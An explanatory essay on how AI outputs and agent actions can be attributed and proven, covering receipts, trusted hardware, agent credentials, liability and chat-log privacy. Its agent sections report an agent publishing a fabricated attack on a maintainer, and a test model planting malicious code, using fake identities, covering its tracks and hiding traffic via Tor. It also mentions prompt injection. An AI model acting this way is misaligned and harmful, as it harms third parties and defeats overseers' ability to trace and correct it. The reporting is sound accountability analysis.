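Keeping an old model would be especially useful for testing how readily it produced a falsehood. Google accuses Starbuck of provoking its chatbots, and an expert could test that by asking the same model "Who is Robby Starbuck?" a thousand times. If 300 answers contained a criminal accusation against him, Google's argument would look weak, and if none did, it would look much stronger. An expert could run this test on Gemma today because anyone can download its weights. The results would be less informative for a product that searches the web, unless somebody had also kept the pages the model read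 at the time.

A preserved model could also help test whether a screenshot is genuine. The expert would calculate the probability the model assigns to each token, and a sentence a forger inserted might be very improbable. This is weaker evidence than a receipt, because hidden instructions can make a strange sentence probable, and a careful forger could use the model itself to write the fake.

### Committing to a model without revealing it

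The expert must also know that the preserved model is the one that answered. A developer can make this checkable without revealing the weights by publishing a hash of them on the day it releases the model. Years later, an expert can hash the stored copy and compare the two values.

A hash of the weights alone would be identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a useful commitment would also need to cover the system prompt, any steering vectors or extra weights, the classifiers, and the rules for when another model answers. The developer could put the hashes of all these in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. It could then show a judge the system prompt, prove that the prompt was part of the committed configuration, and keep the rest secret. A short item such as a prompt would need a nonce, as requests do in AEX.

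The developer would publish a new, dated root after every change and include the current one in each receipt. Anthropic would then have had to list its hidden safeguard in the committed configuration or sign a false statement. Users still wouldn't have seen the safeguard, but an inspector could later have determined exactly what was running on 9 June. A large developer would need many roots, because it serves the same model in slightly different forms on different chips and cloud platforms.

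A commitment doesn't show that the model is good, since a developer could commit to a weak model and sell it under an impressive name. An outside evaluator could test the committed version and publish the scores. The commitment also doesn't link the model to a particular answer. Re-running the model can provide that link afterwards, and two other techniques can provide it when the model answers.

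### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware, which RedPill and similar services already use, relies on a chain of signatures. When the server starts, its processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. That software can then hash the model's weights and sign each answer with a key that never leaves protected memory. A user who checks all the signatures learns that a known program, running on a genuine chip with known weights, produced the answer. On recent AI chips, the protection typically slows a large model by only a few per cent. Somebody independent still has to read the program, because the signatures would also be valid for software that secretly rewrites prompts.

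The chips are vulnerable to people with physical access to them. A protected processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory, but in many servers the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. In 2025, several teams of researchers attacked such systems with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. Some recovered the keys that chips use to sign reports about the software they run. With such a key, an operator could run any model and sign a false report about it.

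Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. That is reasonable if a customer is mainly worried about hackers, but here the suspect may be the company that owns the machine. The evidence is stronger when a developer rents servers in another company's data centre, because the two companies would have to collude to fake it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model answered, without requiring trust in a chip. The developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model and produces a short proof that those weights, applied to this input, gave this output. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights. Software makes the proof by turning the model's calculation into a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The developer commits to all the intermediate results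 before learning which random combinations of the equations the proof must satisfy, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail at least one of them.

The method is secure even against a developer that owns all the machines, but it is extremely slow. In 2024, "zkLLM" reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes on one graphics chip. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. At zkLLM's speed, proving five billion ChatGPT answers a day would require about 52 million chips running around the clock, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

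A developer could more realistically prove afterwards which model gave one disputed answer, if it had kept the weights and the input. But proof systems usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer. The proof would also cover only the steps the developer included, so a proof about the model alone would still be valid if a filter had rewritten the question before the model received it.

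| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | Many answers from the suspect endpoint and a trusted one | That the two endpoints differ | Hundreds of requests | No trusted endpoint when the developer is the suspect |
| Fingerprinting | Stored results for known models | Which known model is the closest match | A few dozen questions | Misses changed settings, and sellers can evade known questions |
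| Running the request again | Weights, full input, seed and matching software | Whether one answer fits the named model and settings | Less than generating the answer | Outsiders rarely have the weights or the hidden inputs |
| Trusted hardware | Special chips and a reviewed program | That known software and weights produced an answer | A few per cent in speed | People with physical access can extract keys |
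| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | That the committed weights produced an answer | Minutes per answer for a mid-sized model | Too slow for routine use, and covers only the steps included |

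## Records of what AI agents do

When a model works as an agent, taking actions such as buying goods or changing code, proof of which model answered is only part of the evidence. The model itself only produces text. To buy a ticket, it writes a short structured instruction, called a tool call, that names the seller and the ticket. Separate software carries out the instruction on a website and passes the website's reply back to the model, which then chooses the next step. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

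A developer's signed receipt would cover the tool call but not the purchase. The agent software might have sent the order twice because the first attempt seemed to fail. The website might have displayed the wrong date, or contained hidden instructions for agents to choose the most expensive seats, a trick called prompt injection. Or the user's request might have been vague. At least five parties can be involved: the model's developer, the maker of the agent software, the deployer who starts the agent, the user it works for (often also the deployer) and the website. Each may be able to point truthfully to something another party did, and none of them sees the whole sequence.

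### An attack on a volunteer programmer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires each contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". He says the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

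The post was public, so nobody needed a receipt to prove what it contained, but nobody knew whose agent had written it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install at home, so no company could look up the owner or switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove control of the account, much as a signature proves control of a private key, without revealing the person's name.

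He also studied when the agent was active on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's volunteers share code. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have ordered the attack.

After six days, the operator wrote anonymously to Shambaugh. They called the agent a social experiment and claimed to have supervised it with messages of five to ten words. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model behind the attack as unknown.

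The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. He could not be more certain because he had no logs beyond GitHub's. The operator's messages and dated copies of the personality file would have settled most of the question, but only the operator could supply them. Signed receipts from the model companies would also have gone to the operator, who could have released only those favourable to them.

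The agent posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. It said that the operator had advised it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack, and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh was right to give the comment little weight, because an agent's account of who controls it is no better as evidence than Gemini's count of its own users in Starbuck's case.

GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for an automated account, but Shambaugh did not know who that person was. He slightly overstated the problem when he called the agent untraceable, because a court could have ordered GitHub to hand over the account's email address and connection records. However, a careful operator can make both useless for identification.

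### A test that left a full record

Five months later, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also acted against strangers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

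In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

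That maintainer would have found the fake accounts harder to trace than MJ Rathbun's, which openly belonged to an AI. The institute could trace them because it owned the machines. Its security staff noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They then had transcripts to search, knew which model had produced each one, and could help GitHub remove what the agents had left behind. This was possible because the institute, as the deployer, had kept records and was willing to publish what it found, not because the agents were labelled. MJ Rathbun's operator was a private person with good reasons to stay quiet.

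Neither the institute nor Anthropic disowned the incident. The institute acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access, and that a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to treat the task as impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic's first statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mostly about how the industry should test agents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed this incident and three in the company's own testing partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The institute and Anthropic both published longer investigations on 23 October, and Anthropic's, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), accepts that Mythos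 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

The transcripts did not settle why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A log of an agent's reasoning can therefore prove what the model wrote before it acted, but is much weaker evidence of why it acted.

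Even complete logs help only if somebody searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, and Anthropic didn't notice the record of it until August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

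### Signing an agent's web requests

A website cannot count on every deployer to keep logs and own up. It could at least ask agents to identify themselves when they arrive. Programs already send websites a line of text naming the software in use, but anyone can write "Chrome" in that line. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers at the IETF have been developing, replaces the unsupported name with a signature:

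1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before the agent contacts a shop, the company's software signs selected parts of the request, including the shop's web address, together with an expiry time.
3. The request tells the shop where to find the public key.
4. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature has expired or was meant for another website, the shop rejects it.

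OpenAI adopted this kind of signature in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser on a user's behalf. The IETF set up a working group on these signatures the same year. The group was still revising its drafts in early 2026, but the drafts build on a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF finished in 2024.

A shop that stores one of these signed requests can prove that a system holding OpenAI's key contacted it. The signature doesn't identify the user or the instruction behind the visit. It may not cover the order either, because order details are usually in the body of the request, which is covered only if the signer chooses to include a hash of it. The key also belongs to whoever runs the agent, who may not be the model's developer. MJ Rathbun's operator could have met the method's requirements by registering a new web address under a false name and publishing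 a key there.

### Linking an agent to a person

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, have its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Someone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up the system's safety certificates and past incidents, or to find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought identifiers would be most useful where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people.

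The institute's incident shows why identifying an account isn't enough. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone who treated each account as a single agent would have mixed up the actions of several. Instance identifiers would distinguish the agents, provided the deployer's software attached the identifier and the agent couldn't remove it.

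An identifier still doesn't prove that a particular person authorised the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to prove this by extending the technology behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. It uses three signed credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent to do certain things until a certain time. A website can check all three before it acts on a request.

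Users would also benefit if agents had separate credentials, because website logs would then show which actions an agent took. Many people let an agent work in an account where they have already logged in, so the website's log attributes every click to them. A customer who complains that the agent bought the wrong thing then has no easy way to show that an agent was involved.

Limits on permission work best for things software can measure, such as an amount of money. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to write a blog, and a credential that allowed it to publish there would have permitted the attack on Shambaugh as well as a post about physics. Shambaugh would have learned from the credential whose agent it was, but the credential would not have prevented the attack.

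In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards body, published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. Among other things, the centre asked how organisations could keep tamper-evident logs of agents' actions and connect each action to the human who authorised it. The centre was only gathering comments for a possible demonstration project, so the paper places no duty on any company.

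### A disputed ticket purchase

Records of payments are more developed, since banks and shops already need evidence for disputes. In September 2025 Google and more than 60 partners announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in which buyers and sellers sign statements called mandates. In the version announced then, the seller signs the exact basket of goods, and a user who is present then approves and signs it. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions the agent must meet. A further mandate records, for the bank and the card network, that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

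Imagine that Ana wants two tickets for a concert on 12 June, and that sales open while she is asleep. She authorises her agent to spend up to $200. In the morning she finds that it has bought two non-refundable tickets for 13 June, for $180. If every party had signed its part, and the model's developer also issued receipts (which AP2 does not require), she could collect these records:

| Record | Who signed it | What the signer can't credibly deny | What it leaves open |
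| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent mandate | Ana | She authorised two tickets for 12 June, for up to $200 | Whether the agent obeyed |
| Receipt for the tool call | The model's developer | The model chose 13 June | Why it chose that date |
| Web request | The company running the agent | Its agent contacted the seller | What the agent ordered, if the signature omits the body |
| Signed basket | The seller | It offered two tickets for 13 June at $180 | What its website displayed beforehand |

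The intent mandate and the basket give different dates, so Ana can show that she never authorised this purchase. The seller can show that it supplied exactly what it offered. The agent company and the developer must then argue over the loss, with the receipt as evidence. The tool call contains 13 June, so the mistake came from the model. If it had contained 12 June, the agent company's software must have changed the date. However, the agent company chose the model and wrote its instructions. The contract between the two companies would probably decide who pays.

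An intent mandate contains the agent's restatement of what the user wants. If Ana's had read "two tickets for the weekend of 12 June" and she had approved it with her thumb without reading closely, she would have authorised the tickets she got. Unlike a server's automatic signature, Ana's signature is supposed to express agreement, so it counts as evidence for legal attribution as well as authenticity.

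If the seller's page had listed the concert under the wrong date, the four signatures would not show it, and someone would need a copy of the page to find the error. The signatures also would not show whether a hidden instruction on the page had steered the agent to 13 June. AP2 supplies evidence, but the card networks' rules and the law still determine who bears the loss.

Ana could have avoided almost all of this by staying up to sign the final basket, but then she would have needed the agent much less.

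### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Google does with Gemma, has no log of how downloaded copies are used and can't sign receipts for them. Users could remove any signing feature the developer built into the software. Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, and said platforms should have a duty to enforce them. He acknowledged that the large AI companies' safeguards have no effect on open models running on personal computers.

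Records that depend on the developer don't work for open-weight models, but records that depend on the deployer or the user still can. Ana could sign an intent mandate for an agent running on a downloaded model, and her bank would have no reason to care which model chose the tickets. An open-weight agent could also sign its web requests with its operator's key. Banks and sellers can require such credentials by refusing payments without them.

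Speech is harder to control this way. MJ Rathbun needed only a blog and a GitHub account. A platform that required credentials from agents would first have to distinguish them from people, and Mythos 5's fake identities show that an agent can pose as several people at once. The platform could avoid this problem by requiring credentials from everyone, but human contributors would then lose their anonymity because of what other people's software did.

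### Whether the developer or the deployer should answer

MJ Rathbun's operator chose the software, gave it a place to publish and took little interest in what it wrote. They left it running for six days after it published the attack. Each model company saw at most fragments of its work, and if an open model wrote the post, that model's developer may have seen nothing. The operator could have prevented the harm most easily and should answer for it, even if the most favourable version of their story is true. American contract law already treats such programs as tools of the people who use them, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient about a published attack.

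The institute's case is less one-sided. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer, and an ordinary business that gave the model a difficult task might not have expected it to try. Anthropic had more reason to expect it, because its earlier safety reports had described the motivated reasoning and the willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. But the institute had switched off the filters and opened the internet connection, and neither company sells these models to the public set up that way.

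A reasonable rule would let the victim claim from the deployer, and let the deployer recover the money from the developer if the model had exceeded its instructions in a way the developer knew was likely. The victim would not have to work out which of several companies caused the failure. Deployers would also have a reason to keep prompts, tool calls and receipts, since they would need them to recover anything from the developer. But developers could use their contracts to avoid reimbursing deployers. A sole trader who deployed a model under consumer terms that cap the developer's liability at $100 would pay the victim in full and recover almost nothing, so the rule would need a legal limit on such caps.

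All this assumes that the victim can find the deployer. When the deployer is anonymous and the model is open-weight, the developer has little power to prevent a particular attack if it can't see, stop or update the copy in use, even though it is the only party the victim can identify. The developer could fairly be held responsible for dangers it knew about when it released the weights, but it shouldn't have to compensate for every harm caused by people who download them.

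### The case against compulsory identification

A law could require every agent to identify itself and its deployer. The most practical objection is that websites would use this information to keep out agents they didn't like, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about such an attempt. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop inside the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome traffic and got around a technical block. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for customers with their permission, and accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising.

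On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity's Comet had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The federal appeals court for the region put her order on hold about a week later, after Perplexity appealed. Neither ruling finally decided whether a website may turn away an agent that a customer has sent.

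If Comet had signed every request, Amazon could not have complained that the agent was disguised, but it could have blocked the agent at once. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has an interest in keeping rivals out. It also has a better reason for caution, because an agent inside a customer's account could follow a hidden instruction to order goods or reveal an address, and the customer might well blame Amazon. Lawmakers could forbid large platforms from refusing an agent merely because a competitor made it, but a platform could usually give a security reason instead.

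Smaller operators face a related problem. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, but each website owner has to decide which keys to trust, and many will leave the decision to the few companies that filter their traffic. Those companies will recognise OpenAI's key, but may not recognise the key of a student who has written an agent at home, or of a blind person whose agent operates websites that a screen reader can't handle.

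Compulsory identification would also burden honest people more than the people it is aimed at. Someone who wants to harass a stranger will not sign the request, and Mythos 5 had to hide its origin to make its fake identities useful. Most website visits are unsigned, many of them by people who have done nothing wrong, and a website that treated them all as suspicious would lose many customers. Supporters can reply that thieves also remove number plates and a car without them attracts attention, but that is because nearly every car is supposed to have them.

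The objections are weaker against a narrower duty. Agents could still read public pages without identifying themselves, but would need a credential to spend money, make contracts or contact strangers, which are the kinds of activity Chan and colleagues had in mind. The website would see only a random identifier, and a separate company would hold the deployer's name and release it if a court ordered it to. Enforcement would still be easier for payments than for blog posts. But an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who seems to have been more careless than malicious, might have complied, and Shambaugh could then have sent them a message on the first day.

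## What permanent records cost in privacy

If agents had to identify themselves, their operators would lose some anonymity. Conversation records detailed enough to bind developers would expose ordinary users more, because an answer rarely means much without the question, and the question may be a confession, a list of symptoms or an account of a friend's marriage. A company that puts a chatbot on the internet expects strangers to read and repeat its answers, but users often expect that no person will read what they type.

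### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The copyright case by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI made record-keeping a practical privacy problem for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they suspected that people who used it to get round a paywall would delete those chats.

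Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the order to keep users' chats an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, and that the district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place in June. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and some API customers, but when anyone else deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from their view while OpenAI kept a copy. The requirement to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to drop it, but OpenAI still had to store the chats it had already saved under the order.

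The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, and the publishers say they asked for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI (2025) then objected in court to handing over the whole sample, citing an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the "surprising failure of anonymization". Ohm discusses the internet company AOL's 2006 release of 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. People usually tell a chatbot more about themselves than a search engine, so the risk of identification is real, whatever OpenAI's motives for raising it.

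Wang replied that OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details, together with the court's confidentiality orders, would fail to protect users. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the chats' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it also restricted access so that the Times could not copy or print irrelevant data.

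The two sides also disagreed over how to remove identifying details. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, made by an AI tool. Wang called the result "mind boggling" and the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. OpenAI had reason both to protect its users and to give its opponents as little as possible, and outsiders could not tell from the redacted text which had counted for more. When Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March, she told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows these lawsuits. She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified about its data.

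On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that after the lawsuit began, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chats so that nobody could search them, and destroyed virtually all its API logs along with billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. They allege that it kept deleting after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million chats in the agreed sample because the originals were gone. They also say OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for particular articles when it already had 78 million chats stripped of identifying details. The public version of the brief redacts most of the testimony behind that last claim.

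The publishers want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to make an "end run around proving their case". The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of early November, the court had not decided whether training on the articles was lawful.

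Some of the evidence that the publishers say OpenAI destroyed consists of chats that users had asked it to delete. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was telling those users that a court had forced it to keep their deleted chats. If the publishers are right, it was still deleting many of them. Users could not find out whether their chats were being kept, and the publishers needed two rounds of testimony to make even a disputed case. By then the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

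### Prosecutors and buyers

A chat can also become evidence against the person who typed it. Bradley Heppner, a financier whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after he learned he was a target. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents fell under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential talks between lawyers and clients from the other side.

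In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the argument for three reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might disclose their chats to others, including regulators, so Heppner could not have expected confidentiality. And Heppner had consulted Claude on his own initiative, not to get legal advice from it. Rakoff found the third reason less clear-cut, and suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. Because they had not, a separate protection for material that lawyers prepare for a case did not apply either. Another court did protect such material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, so American law on this is unsettled (AI Law Wiki, *United States v Heppner*).

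Rakoff also cited Stein's order in the OpenAI case for the view that users have no "substantial privacy interests" in chats they voluntarily disclose to a platform that keeps them. This seems stronger than what Stein decided, since he approved a balancing of users' privacy against the publishers' needs, which implies that users had some privacy interest.

The agents found the documents in Heppner's house, not through Anthropic, so a receipt that only the user holds would have been just as exposed. Signatures would have changed nothing because nobody disputed that the documents were genuine. If Heppner had called them forgeries, though, valid receipts would have given the prosecution strong evidence that they were genuine.

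A developer's records can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected, noting that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the buyer's contract required a court order transferring the chats without asking users again. The same buyer won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. A hearing to approve the sale is due on 7 and 8 December,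 according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

### What happened with email

None of those chats was signed. Email shows what signatures add, because providers have signed ordinary people's messages for well over a decade.

Email providers sign outgoing messages to stop spammers from faking the sender's address. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's provider signs the body of each message and some of its headers. The recipient's provider fetches the public key from the domain name system and checks that the message came from, say, gmail.com. It needs the signature only during delivery, but the signature stays in the stored email, so anyone who later steals the mailbox can use it to prove to strangers that the messages are real.

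Willison notes in *Ok Google* that after hackers took the emails of John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, outsiders could use DKIM signatures to confirm that the leaked messages were genuine. In 2022 the Washington Post asked two experts to examine a copy of the drive from Hunter Biden's laptop, and signatures authenticated almost 22,000 emails, some of them years old. Readers had a fair interest in knowing whether this political material was real, but the same kind of signature would also let a blackmailer prove that emails stolen from a private person are genuine.

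One of the Post's two experts, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, had already proposed a remedy. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020), he asked Google to change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Once an old private key is public, anyone can sign a fake email with it, so a valid signature from that period no longer proves that an email is genuine. Publishing old keys doesn't interfere with spam filtering, because the filters have already checked those messages.

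Google does not seem to have taken up the idea, but some people who run their own mail servers have. The owner of the site rya.nc changes keys daily and has published the old ones for years. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a free tool that does the same.

*KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, builds the idea into the signatures themselves, which it calls forward-forgeable. The provider derives its keys from one master key in a tree, with keys for years at the top, then months, days and short periods such as 15 minutes. Anyone who has the key for a day can compute all the keys below it. The provider signs each email with the key for its short period and publishes that key soon afterwards. Once a whole day or month has passed, the provider needs to publish only the key for that day or month, and anyone can then forge mail from any moment in that period. A thief who breaks in a week later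 can't use the signatures to prove that the emails are genuine, because the thief could have made those signatures.

Publishing old keys takes proof away from thieves but leaves courts with some. In a forum thread started by awulf, a commenter called tptacek argued that a court could still order the provider to produce its record of having checked the message on arrival, which a thief can't do. But the judge would have to trust the provider's record again.

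That is a serious drawback when the provider is the opponent, as a chatbot's developer would be. As a compromise, a developer could issue receipts that expire, by signing answers with keys that it promises to publish after three years. That would have been long enough for Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. Once the keys were public, a thief who broke into an old account could not use the receipts to prove what the chatbot had said. Independent timestamps would undermine this protection, because a thief who obtained one could prove that the receipt existed before the key became public.

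### Guessing a request from its hash

A receipt that contains only hashes can still reveal a short request to someone who guesses it. Suppose a thief steals a receipt containing the SHA-256 hash of a colleague's request and suspects the request was about an illness. The thief writes down 1,000 ways to begin a medical question, such as "What are the early symptoms of", and combines each with 1,000 illnesses. An ordinary laptop can hash these million candidates in about a second. If one matches, the thief knows the question, because the chance that any of a million wrong guesses would match is about 1 in 10⁷¹. The thief must also reproduce the formatting and settings exactly, but can learn most of those by sending their own request. A good graphics card computes around 20 billion of these hashes a second, so even a trillion candidates would take less than a minute.

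The user's software can prevent this by choosing a random secret k for each request and having the developer sign

c = SHA-256(k ‖ request)

If the secret k is 128 bits long, each candidate text has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. Computing all of them for a million candidates would take the same graphics card roughly 5 × 10²⁶ years. The user keeps k with the text and gives both to a judge when needed. The answer needs a secret too, since an answer like "Yes" is easier to guess than any question.

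All this depends on keeping k out of the receipt. AEX's optional random value is part of the signed statement, so it hides a request from someone who sees only the hash, but not from a thief who has the whole receipt. A thief who takes the receipt from the user's computer will probably find the text and the secret there too.

### Binding the developer without exposing everyone

The simplest design leaves the receipt with the user and lets the developer delete the conversation, so the developer has nothing for a court to demand or for a buyer to acquire in bankruptcy. A court can still order the user to produce the receipt, or issue a search warrant for it. Anyone who obtains the receipt, the text and the secret can verify them, and the developer can't deny the answer. The user keeps a partial defence, because the developer's signature proves what somebody asked the model but not who typed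 it.

A designated-verifier signature convinces only one chosen person. In the version that Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo published in 1996, the signer proves that "either I signed this, or I have the verifier's private key". The verifier knows that they did not make the signature, so the signer must have, but nobody else can rule out that the verifier made it.

If the user were the chosen verifier, the receipt would convince only the user, so it would be useless in a dispute. The developer could instead designate an ombudsman or a tribunal. But a newspaper that obtained a leaked receipt would still believe it, because a tribunal is unlikely to forge chats. Stronger versions avoid this by making receipts impossible to check without the verifier's private key. Users then couldn't check their own receipts, and would have to send a few to the tribunal now and then to make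 sure the developer was issuing valid ones.

David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen's undeniable signatures, from 1989, suit this problem better. Nobody can check one without the signer's help, but the signer can't successfully lie about it. Chaum had software companies in mind, which might want to confirm a program's origin to paying customers only. The calculations use a set of numbers, a group of prime size q, in which raising a number to a secret power is easy and working out the power afterwards is infeasible. It could work like this for a chatbot:

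1. The developer chooses a secret exponent x and publishes g and y = gˣ.
2. It converts the question and answer into a number h in the group and gives the user the signature z = hˣ.
3. Later, a judge who wants to check z picks two random numbers, a and b, and sends the developer c = zᵃyᵇ.
4. The developer removes its secret exponent by computing d = c^(1/x), and returns d.
5. The judge accepts the signature if d = hᵃgᵇ.

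If z is genuine, c is (hᵃgᵇ)ˣ, and removing the exponent x gives the expected hᵃgᵇ. If z is a forgery, the developer has only a one-in-q chance of passing the check, because many pairs of a and b produce the same c. A related procedure lets the developer prove that a forgery is not its own, but it can't do this for a genuine signature. A judge can therefore order the developer to confirm or disown the receipt. If the developer refuses, the judge can infer that the receipt is genuine.

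An undeniable signature can be verified only with the developer's help, so a thief who steals one can't prove anything with it, since the developer has no reason to help. A journalist needs the same help, and the developer might confirm the receipts that make it look good and stay silent about the rest. If the developer has gone out of business and discarded its private key, nobody can verify the signature. Chaum's 1994 solution to that problem lets the signer name another party who can also confirm signatures, and a court or an ombudsman could hold that role.

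Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 so that people could report abuse in encrypted chats the company couldn't read. The sender's app hashes each message with a random key and sends the hash along with the encrypted text. Facebook then uses its own secret key to add a code that ties the hash to the sender and the time. To report a message, the recipient reveals the text and the random key to Facebook, which checks the hash and the code. Facebook can then verify who sent the message, but outsiders can't, because Facebook could have faked the code.

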